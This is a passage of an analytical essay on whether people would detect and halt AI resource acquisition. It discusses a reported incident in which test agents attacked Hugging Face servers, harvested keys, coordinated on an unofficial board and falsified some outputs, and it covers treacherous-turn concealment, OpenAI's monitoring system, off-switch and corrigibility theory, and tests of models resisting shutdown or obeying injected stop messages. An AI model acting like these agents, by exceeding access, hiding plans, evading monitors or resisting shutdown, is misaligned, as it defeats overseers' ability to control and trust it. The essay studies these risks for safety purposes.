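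These cases support the claim that someone would notice. People or machines detected the traces that resource acquisition left on a firewall, a credit card, an overloaded server and another company's systems. However, the people who suffered a loss often had little power over the agents. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems but could not stop them from running. Agents went on to attack OpenAI's infrastructure six days later.

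OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that uses AI to examine agents' written reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding anything worrying. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This would be a change from June, when the test continued even though staff had confirmed that agents were using the package server in unintended ways.

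OpenAI claims that this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its methods for finding such behaviour after it knew what the incident looked like, and it does not report how many false alarms the monitor raises. If it raises many, staff may dismiss them, as hospital staff do with alarms from patient monitors.

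### What the agents were trying to get

Most of the agents that drove the incident had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass the test anyway. OpenAI describes them as trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. On either account, the agents had a limited goal and were not trying to gain as much computing power or money as possible.

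The agents could have reached that goal within hours of starting the main message board, when they worked out how to calculate the answers without carrying out the attacks the test required. They did not rely on this because they believed the scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the days the agents spent searching were unnecessary.

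The group's growth also differed from a runaway process. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours, 76. If that number had kept growing by the same percentage every three hours, it would have passed a million within four days. But only about 1,200 agents took part over five days, because the group could recruit only from agents that OpenAI's researchers had launched. There is no report of the agents starting large numbers of new copies of themselves.

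At least one agent, which had coordinated much of the work on the board, also seemed to lose interest in the attack when further access stopped looking useful. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines running the test, and it seemed to turn away after other agents found no connection, although its record ends soon afterwards. An agent seeking access for its own sake would have had a reason to continue.

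Still, the agents took far more access than their tasks could have required, even though their goal was limited. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and collected keys to its private network, cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging. Useful information could have been anywhere, so almost any new access might have helped them. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes the unauthorised internet access as a clear case of resource acquisition.

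Limits on individual agents also failed to limit the group. Each agent had a fixed budget, but its discoveries stayed on the message board after it stopped. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of others. Some agents with little budget left ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk but gave the others useful information. To limit such a group, an operator would have to restrict what agents can pass on as well as how long each one runs.

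The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought the research would help the group, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over to the unofficial board.

These accounts of motive may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. About 7% of the records also contained outputs the agents had falsified, though all the examples found were small tests.

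In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that describing the incident as machines going rogue is the wrong story and distracts from the real problem. Human decisions do explain much of what happened. OpenAI switched off safeguards for the test, gave agents a shared password, included tasks that may have been impossible, and let the test continue after the June alert. The earlier comparison of test and production settings suggests that the agents might have behaved very differently with the company's usual instructions and software. The delays are still relevant, because people will make such decisions with more capable agents too.

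### What the record leaves out

OpenAI's account is unusually detailed, but Platformer points out that US law did not require the company to publish it. Outsiders have checked only part of it. Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents' behaviour up to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's security or its response. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that there is still no independent account of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The timings for 19 July therefore come only from OpenAI.

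The public response has so far produced few obligations. 80,000 Hours lists an oversight letter in which members of Congress, led by Representative Greg Casar, asked 23 questions. Casar later called OpenAI's reply "insufficient". On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a non-binding call for collective defence against AI-driven cyberattacks.

Many more incidents have occurred than the few with a published timeline. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Not all of these involved taking resources. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.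 This would let researchers compare how long different companies take to detect incidents, instead of relying on the cases that became news.

Some incidents that companies discover may never reach the public. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. It also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. These brief second-hand accounts don't establish how often such incidents happen or how quickly staff responded.

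Like the older software failures, the published cases are a biased sample. They leave out agents that a limit stopped immediately and any that nobody has detected, so they cannot be used to estimate how long detection typically takes.

Some cases may plausibly have gone undetected. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assesses the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. This isn't evidence that any agents have done so. But several of the known cases were discovered through signs such as outages or surprising bills, and a small group that used little computing power might not cause either.

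## Would excessive resource use be hidden, or look like success?

A large rise in an AI's resource use could fail to alarm anyone because the AI conceals it, or because people see it and take it as a sign of success. Hiding a large amount of computing power for long looks difficult, because many people handle the machines and the bills. But if its operators are glad to supply more, the AI would only have to hide what it will eventually do with the resources.

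### The treacherous turn

Bostrom described the best-known form of concealment in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints. In what he called a treacherous turn, an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and more so as it becomes more capable. Once it is strong enough, it abandons cooperation without warning and pursues its own goal. The usual version of the argument has four premises:

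1. The system has a goal that people would not accept if they knew about it.
2. It foresees that people will interrupt or retrain it if they find out.
3. It can model its overseers well enough to know what would alarm them.
4. It gains more by waiting than by acting now.

The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* explains why an agent's behaviour might change at a particular level of capability. While people can still shut it down, the agent does better by trading with them and seeming friendly. Once it can resist shutdown, it can take what it wants by force. Its goal stays the same, so its early good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act later.

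A simple calculation shows when waiting pays. Let *p* be the chance that the system succeeds if it acts now, *q* the chance if it acts later, and *r* the chance that people replace it in the meantime. A system that cares only about succeeding, and not about when, will wait if

(1 − *r*) × *q* > *p*.

Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of success if it acts today and a 90% chance if it acts in a year. If there is a 30% chance that people replace it before then, waiting gives it a 63% chance of success, so it waits. If the chance of replacement is 80%, waiting gives it only an 18% chance, so it does better to act today. That attempt would probably fail, and the failure could warn people of the danger. AI companies replace their models often, so the fourth premise may not hold for many systems.

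Bostrom's partial answer was that an AI might accept being replaced if it expected its successor to have a similar goal. It might even malfunction deliberately, in a way that reassured the engineers investigating it and led them to trust the next system more.

If some systems can hide their goals, passing safety tests is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a new system is safe, a 40% chance that it has a flaw that each test has an even chance of revealing, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and can pass any test. Ten clean tests would nearly rule out the ordinary flaw, raising the chance that the system is safe to 83% and the chance that it is dangerous and hiding it to 17%. Another thousand clean tests would barely change either figure. The 10% is an assumption and not evidence that concealment is likely, but developers who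 worry about concealment need some other kind of evidence, such as an understanding of how the system works inside.

Bostrom also described a treacherous turn that begins without deception. An AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do so only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes capable enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then it had no secret plan, so even a perfect lie detector would not have detected one.

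### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect no clear warning

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. In the supplement's *Will there be warning shots?*, they answer "Maybe" but argue that no warning would come from a superintelligence itself. They reason that an AI capable of killing everyone could also foresee how people might stop it, and would not make a clumsy mistake that gave them the chance. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, they add that such an AI would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could escape human control.

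If this is right, any warning has to come from a weaker AI, and people may learn the wrong lesson from it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to create a bioweapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was the terrorist, and that they should hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

They also doubt that danger grows in step with capability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Escape attempts might stay rare and incompetent until one succeeded, and by then people would have heard so many such stories that another would not be news.

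A warning also helps only those who can work out what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable causes and changed the spacecraft, and six of the seven missions NASA later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot do the same, because they train their systems without understanding them in detail. When a model misbehaves, developers retrain it until the behaviour is rare. As Steven Adler explains in his review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares think that people could solve the problem by trial and error if they survived their errors, but that the first failure with a superintelligence might leave no one to try again.

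Part of the no-warning argument is true almost by definition. If a superintelligence is a system that people cannot beat, they cannot learn from fighting one. It is unclear whether weaker systems would give a warning that people act on. In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to earlier signs as a collective shrug. The Hugging Face incident only partly fits that description. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alert, but the company stopped all training and use of the main model a month later.

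### Weaker systems and visible failures

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not clearly explain why they expect a sudden jump from AIs weak enough to study safely to the first AI that could defeat humanity. If capability rises more smoothly, there should be a period when some systems are ambitious enough to try something dangerous but not skilled enough to hide it. People would also see other disruption, such as job losses, scams and perhaps bioterrorism, and might demand regulation long before anyone built a superintelligence.

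In the book's story, an AI called Sable takes over the world. Its developers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an autonomous AI even after it starts a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds this implausible for a world that has already had years of experience with powerful AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the book for its lack of evidence. Existing models have sometimes concealed misbehaviour, mostly in tests, but the published cases do not show a model hiding a long-term plan to gain resources.

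AI systems' failures so far support Kraus's view, since people caught those systems. However, nobody can count the systems people have missed, and catching weak systems proves little about whether people would catch strong ones. It does give people practice, and it makes a world as unsuspecting as Sable's less likely.

### What it costs to hide

A process also becomes harder to hide as it grows. One that uses no more chips than a heavy user may escape attention, but to grow much larger, it has to risk being seen, seize a lot of resources at once, or find somebody willing to pay. Deception takes effort too. The cryptocurrency miner Charles Parks had to keep inventing names and excuses.

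A large process would also have to fool many people at once. Suppose 20 parties, including cloud providers, banks and power companies, each have only a 10% chance of noticing something wrong. If those chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one party notices. But if all 20 rely on the same monitoring software, a single failure could cause them all to miss the problem. In the extreme case, where either all of them notice or none do, the chance falls to 10%.

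The essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* imagines how an AI might defeat all the parties watching it. Stuxnet was a computer worm that fed false information to technicians at Iran's Natanz nuclear site while it did its damage. In the essay, a superhuman AI gains control of an AI company by giving it good advice, secretly installs copies of itself in rival companies' systems, and eventually controls what human experts see on their screens. This scenario is speculative and assumes the AI can hack nearly everyone without making a serious mistake. Still, it shows why having many parties watching may not be enough, since they may all rely on the same instruments.

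Kraus suggests using cheap language models to check more advanced systems' memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. He adds that an AI trying to take over would face billions of people and perhaps billions of other AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agents might cooperate with one another and exclude people. The disagreement is largely about whether the monitors would fail independently, and nobody has tested that against a system much more capable than its monitors.

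### Growth that people approve of

An AI does not have to hide its resource use if people are happy to provide the resources. In *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, the AI's robots are so profitable that many people support building more of them. Christiano developed a much less dramatic version of this idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought failure would probably not look like a sudden attack by a powerful, malicious AI, and described two other processes.

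In the first half of his account, AI makes it easier to pursue whatever people can measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than actual crimes, and an investor can measure wealth on paper more easily than real control over resources. At first, improving the measure also improves what people care about. As AI systems search through more strategies, they find ways to improve the measure without helping. Reported crime might fall because the police suppress complaints, for example. People would fix some of these problems by choosing better measures, but eventually the systems would become too complex for them to do so without more AI.

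There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano expected that people would actually become richer for a while, and that experts would sincerely disagree about whether things were going well. He also expected popular pressure for reform, but thought it would generally be badly directed, and that a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. This makes the detection lag hard to measure, because if the behaviour changes gradually from wanted to unwanted, people may not agree on when the problem began.

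The second half of Christiano's account concerns systems that seek influence. Such a system has good reason to perform well in training and in its job, because people give more work to systems that perform well. If developers reward systems that seem honest and straightforward, seeming honest and straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. The system would provide useful services and make money for its owners. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such a system, but he thought it very plausible that it would happen by default.

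He also gave a reason to expect few warnings even without a brilliantly deceptive AI. Automated systems might fail badly from time to time, and people would learn to stop small failures early. If they did this well, they might never see a medium-sized failure that prompted a larger response. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might set off many failures at once, in a world too dependent on automation to recover. This scenario ends violently, but only after most of the resources have changed hands peacefully.

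In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse the process. He imagined that they had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees". AIs that opposed going back would then be doing almost all the work in the world. People might fully understand the problem and still have no other way to get the work done.

### Prosperity with a shrinking human share

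Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from AI systems to whole societies. They say people would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it.

They start by observing that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. People influence these institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being necessary, since firms need workers and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI does most of the work, people lose much of this influence, even if they keep all their formal rights.

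People could lose control to AI systems without any of them seizing power. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that lets faster AI systems decide. Workers may stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes replacing them more attractive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this as a loss of control involving many agents and no single defining event. No single machine's behaviour would therefore alert people to the problem.

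Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose their share of economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could be mistaken for success. For example, if people direct 90% of an economy worth 100 units, and later 20% of one worth 1,000, their spending rises from 90 units to 200, so most of them feel better off. But the part of the economy they do not direct grows from 10 units to 800. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that nearly all economic activity could end up serving AI operations, including building vast computing infrastructure for purposes irrelevant to people. Economic statistics would record this as growth, although it would be resource acquisition on the scale of the paperclip story.

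Excessive resource use could show up in one way that people might dislike, as expensive food and housing in an economy that otherwise looked rich. The supply of land, energy and raw materials is harder to increase than that of software or entertainment, so AI systems could outbid people for them. People would notice the high prices, but they might blame landlords, power companies or the government, and the fifth of the economy that they still directed might not be enough to change much.

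### Corporations as paperclip maximisers

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross has argued that something like this is already happening without advanced AI. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a December 2017 talk in Leipzig, he compared corporations to paperclip maximisers. According to Boing Boing's summary (2017), he sees corporations as "slow AIs" that people built to pursue one kind of growth above every moral consideration.

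Loukides (2019), in *Maximizing paper clips*, combines this with a point from the publisher Tim O'Reilly. O'Reilly worries less about financial software going wrong, as it did in the Flash Crash, than about what it does when it works properly and maximises short-term returns to shareholders. Loukides gives the overheating of the planet as an example of the result.

The comparison with a public company is useful because such a company hides very little of its growth. It publishes its sales, staff numbers and plans to expand. People see this growth as good news, and investors reward it.

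But the comparison oversimplifies how companies behave. A commenter in a MetaFilter discussion, *Dude you broke the future* (2018), objected that companies belong to a society and an economy, and adapt to how others respond. Bostrom's machine pursues its goal regardless of outside feedback. A paperclip company, by contrast, would run out of money if it made far more clips than anyone wanted.

### Would markets, law and politics correct it?

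Societies correct companies in other ways too, though often slowly. Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry as an example of economic power that influenced both governments and public attitudes for decades. The same history also supports their critics, because politics and law did eventually correct the industry. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and Congress soon required warnings on cigarette packets. In 1998, 34 years after the report, the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states many billions of dollars.

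Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out this kind of resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, and describe a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. People might even react before the harm arrives. Just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to, the expectation of powerful AI could produce mass movements and political conflict before the AI exists.

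This is a strong objection to any claim that disempowerment is the natural result of present trends. It shows that people would probably resist, but not that they would succeed or resist the right thing. Christiano's account includes popular movements for reform, which fail because they are poorly aimed and because countries compete. Jedlička himself expects social reactions to make AI's future take different paths and sometimes reverse, which allows for bad outcomes as well as good ones.

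Much depends on whether people keep political power after losing economic power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to worries about disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting would remain effective. They point out that states funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might become less responsive too. If it also paid most citizens' incomes, it would have economic power over them, whereas citizens now have some over the state.

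The oil comparison is suggestive but inconclusive. Norway earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. This is an argument for acting early. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also recommends early action, proposing a tax on each token (a small unit of the text a language model processes) before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens who no longer fund them.

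*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that AI agents already help to write laws and will probably do so more, which may make the law less independent of the systems it is meant to control. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it delusional to expect democratic institutions to restrain AI, arguing that they do nothing to reverse the inequality that private economic power already causes. This goes too far, because governments have broken up monopolies, banned products and taxed fortunes, even if they often acted late.

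A different objection is that authorised growth is not a runaway process, because the operators intend every purchase. This is correct, so gradual disempowerment does not refute the reply that "someone would notice". But gradual disempowerment does make that reply less reassuring, because each company may intend its own growth while nobody intends the combined growth, and being able to switch a process off helps only if somebody wants to.

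### One rise in computing use, seen three ways

Suppose a company's use of rented AI chips rises from 1,000 to 4,000 in a month. At $4 per chip per hour, its bill goes from $96,000 to $384,000 a day. If its use kept doubling every two weeks, it would fill a 500,000-chip data centre in about another 14 weeks. The invoice looks the same whether the cause is theft, a fault or a popular product, so people's response depends on what other evidence they see.

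| Cause as people see it | What else they see | Who acts | Likely first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Unknown users, strange network traffic | Security staff and the cloud provider | Cancel the stolen keys and shut down the machines |
| Fault | Duplicated jobs, no extra output | Engineers, pressed by the finance department | Look for the cause, perhaps while the jobs keep running |
| Successful product | New customers, sales of $500,000 a day | Managers and investors | Rent more chips |

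If excessive resource use looks like theft, nearly everyone involved wants it to stop. The company is losing $288,000 a day, which is reason enough for its security staff to cut the thief off. If it looks like a fault, the company loses just as much, but the engineers may hesitate, as Knight Capital's did, because shutting everything down would also interrupt useful work.

If excessive resource use looks like a successful product, nobody inside the company has a reason to act. Sales cover the bill, and the cloud provider also earns more. The people harmed are outside the company, such as households that pay more for electricity or workers whom the product replaces. They cannot see the invoice or close the account, so they would have to persuade a regulator or a legislature, which could take years.

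People can also misidentify the cause of what they see. ROME's developers first blamed its mining on a configuration problem or an outside intruder. In the imaginary advertising case, the accountant mistook fraud for success, and an audit of the clicks would have revealed the fraud. An audit would not expose the kind of influence-seeking system Christiano describes, because its customers and sales would be real.

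A spending limit set in advance would force someone to review the growth whatever its cause. For example, the account could stop expanding at 2,000 chips until a manager approved more. This would catch the theft and the fault within about two weeks. A manager would also review the successful product, but would probably raise the limit after seeing the sales. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore also measure things that no single company's accounts show, such as AI's share of GDP, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major business decisions they make. A government could use those figures to see that the total was growing too fast, but it would still have to decide which profitable, legal and popular businesses to restrain.

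## Would a decision to stop the process work?

Stopping an AI system gets harder as it spreads to more machines and more owners. An operator can usually end a single run within seconds. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers in hours or days, though this would be very disruptive if many customers rely on it. If copies are running on machines the developer does not control, nobody has a tested way to stop them all, and the most drastic options would cause enormous harm. In tests, recent models usually stop when an authorised person tells them to, but some sometimes carry on.

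### Three levels of stopping

| What has to stop | Who can stop it | What stopping costs |
|---|---|---|
| One run of an agent | The person or company running it | Unfinished work |
| A model everywhere its developer hosts it | The developer, and any cloud companies that also offer it | Every customer's service and the developer's income from it |
| Copies on other people's machines | Each machine's owner, or police and governments | Anything from cleaning a few machines to cutting off networks that everyone uses |

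An operator can end a single run without the agent's cooperation by closing the program or cutting the power. But servers the agent has already rented will keep running, and jobs it has scheduled will still start. Stopping the agent partway through a task can also do damage, for example if it has moved only half of a hospital's patient records to a new system.

To withdraw a model, a developer stops serving it and cancels the keys that customers' software uses to reach it. The developer also has to know about every copy, including those in its own research projects. In July 2026, ten days after it began shutting down the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found a copy it had missed.

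Stopping the process would be hardest once a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, had reached somebody else's computer. Someone might steal them, an AI agent might copy them, or the developer might publish them for anyone to download. Qwen 3.8 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is one of these open-weight models. Its roughly 27 billion weights take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on a cheap memory stick. Alibaba could stop offering the file but could not recall the copies. The largest models need racks of expensive chips, so fewer places could run a stolen copy.

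### Why a machine might allow people to switch it off

Even a simple halt can fail if the system can interfere with it, so it matters whether the system has a reason to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

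Suppose the robot is considering buying its owner a plane ticket that she can't return. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the ticket is worth 10 points to her and a 40% chance that it would cost her 8. Switching off is worth 0. The other two options are worth

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8

waiting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is better because the owner knows whether she wants the ticket and will stop a bad purchase. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, but only because it is uncertain about what she wants. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident that she wants the ticket, and what happens if she chooses wrongly a fifth of the time.

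| Robot's confidence | Acting at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Waiting, if she errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting, and it does better to bypass an owner who makes any mistakes. A robot that is 60% confident would prefer to bypass her only if she were wrong more than about 35% of the time. At 99% confidence, it would do so if she were wrong more than 0.8% of the time. Bypassing a person is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the robot people most need to stop, one with a confident but mistaken idea of what they want, would reason in the same way.

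*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot less sure than its evidence warrants becomes less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from her use of the switch. If it had another way to find out, it might disable the switch first, learn what she wanted, and then decide for itself. The argument also assumes a robot that is trying to serve people, whereas a machine certain that its goal is to make paperclips would learn nothing about that goal from someone reaching for the switch.

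### Why a good off switch is hard to design

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked in *Corrigibility* whether engineers could make such a goal-driven machine accept being switched off. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. In their test case, an agent has a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, make sure any programs it builds also obey the button, and otherwise do its job well.

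Engineers could reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but a fixed reward can give it a reason to influence whether that happens. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from carrying on. If shutting down earns 4 points, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down earns 15, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Engineers could instead keep adjusting the reward to equal what the agent would have expected from carrying on. The agent then has no reason to give up even a little reward to change the chance that someone presses the button.

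Soares and colleagues found two faults in this solution. For example, the agent might be writing software to control the machines on a building site. Because it expects full compensation if people shut it down, it would not accept any inconvenience to make the machines obey the button too. Pressing the button could then stop the agent but leave the machines running.

A coin toss shows the other fault. The agent earns 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. Suppose it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands on tails. The button now stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent earns 10, and the compensation for shutdown matches those 10 points. The agent therefore expects 10 points however the coin lands, which gives it a reason to build the arm. In a more serious setting, it might arrange its own shutdown after any bad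 news, or remove whatever would cause a shutdown after good news.

People would also have to decide what shutting down should involve. If the agent is operating heavy machinery, stopping instantly could endanger people nearby, but dismantling everything safely could keep part of the agent running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that no solution met all their requirements.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, showed that the difficulty extends beyond this one method. He proved three theorems about agents whose preferences meet some ordinary-looking conditions. By the first, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to make that happen. The second suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. By the third, a patient agent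 will make sacrifices now to influence the button later. For example, if an agent would lose 100 points from being shut down next month, and it values next month's points at 90% of today's, it would give up as many as 90 points today to be sure of avoiding shutdown. If it valued them at 10%, it would give up no more than 10. But an agent that gives next month so little weight would be bad at long projects, so developers have a reason to build patient ones.

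To be sure of avoiding the problem, engineers would have to build an agent that breaks at least one of Thornley's conditions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that this may be quite natural. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An agent might similarly prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. It would also have to care about not tampering with the shutdown button, because otherwise it might keep people from asking. Thorstad adds that the technical designs meant to guarantee shutdown carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make the agent worse at its job.

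*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes building AI whose final goal is to shut itself down. If such an AI escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of taking over. One objection is that an AI without access to its off switch might threaten or manipulate people into shutting it down. The paper argues that this problem is less serious than critics suggest.

### How language models respond to shutdown

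Present-day language models don't maximise a single goal that an engineer wrote down, so this theory is a limited guide to their behaviour. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether thirteen of them would resist being shut down. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish published the work in September 2025, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* summarises the main results. Each model worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The team counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

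OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction.

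In July 2025, after Palisade had released early results but before its full paper, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They argued that the models had conflicting orders to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and that it was unclear which took priority. In their version of the test, which counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. A warning that it should accept shutdown raised this to 84%. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown took priority and how to comply, it complied every time, even when a message warned that a newer model would replace it. With the same instructions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied every time.

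Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Even if a model never fails in 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. The models may also have recognised that nothing was at stake, since Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the test shows a risk of accidents from unclear instructions, but is weak evidence that models want to survive.

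A commenter on the post objected that this explanation concedes the main point, because a model that resists shutdown after reasoning that it would prevent the task from being finished is doing what instrumental convergence predicts. A member of the team replied that such reasoning depends on the particular task and differs from a general habit of self-preservation. Both descriptions fit the data, and the practical lesson for an operator is the same, because a model without that general habit can still obstruct a shutdown if its instructions seem to put the task first.

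Newer models did much better in a larger test with a different design. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents working on programming and other computer tasks, and observed how seven models responded. They varied the wording and timing of the request across 63,000 tests. Each model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. The models failed to stop in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests on the three sets of tasks.

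The team also ran a smaller version in which models had no way to check the request. In another, where the right response was to carry on, they hid false stop requests in files that the agents read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set of tasks with the most failures.

| Model | Failed to stop, with a way to check | Failed to stop, without one | Stopped for a false request |
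|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

If an agent stops whenever a message tells it to, anyone who can put a sentence in one of its files can halt it, but an agent that distrusts such messages may ignore its own operator. Giving the agent a way to check the sender reduces this problem but does not remove it. On the tasks taken from real developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 received a warning that its budget was running out and that it should stop, and treated this as a reason to apply its fix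 quickly.

These failures are milder than those in Palisade's test. Biyani and colleagues counted a model as failing if it asked for any delay, and in some cases the model agreed to stop but chose the wrong response from the list. They measured how models replied when asked to stop and did not test whether a model would defeat a halt imposed from outside, such as an operator closing the program without asking. However, the model that failed most often was Qwen, the open-weight model that its developer cannot withdraw.

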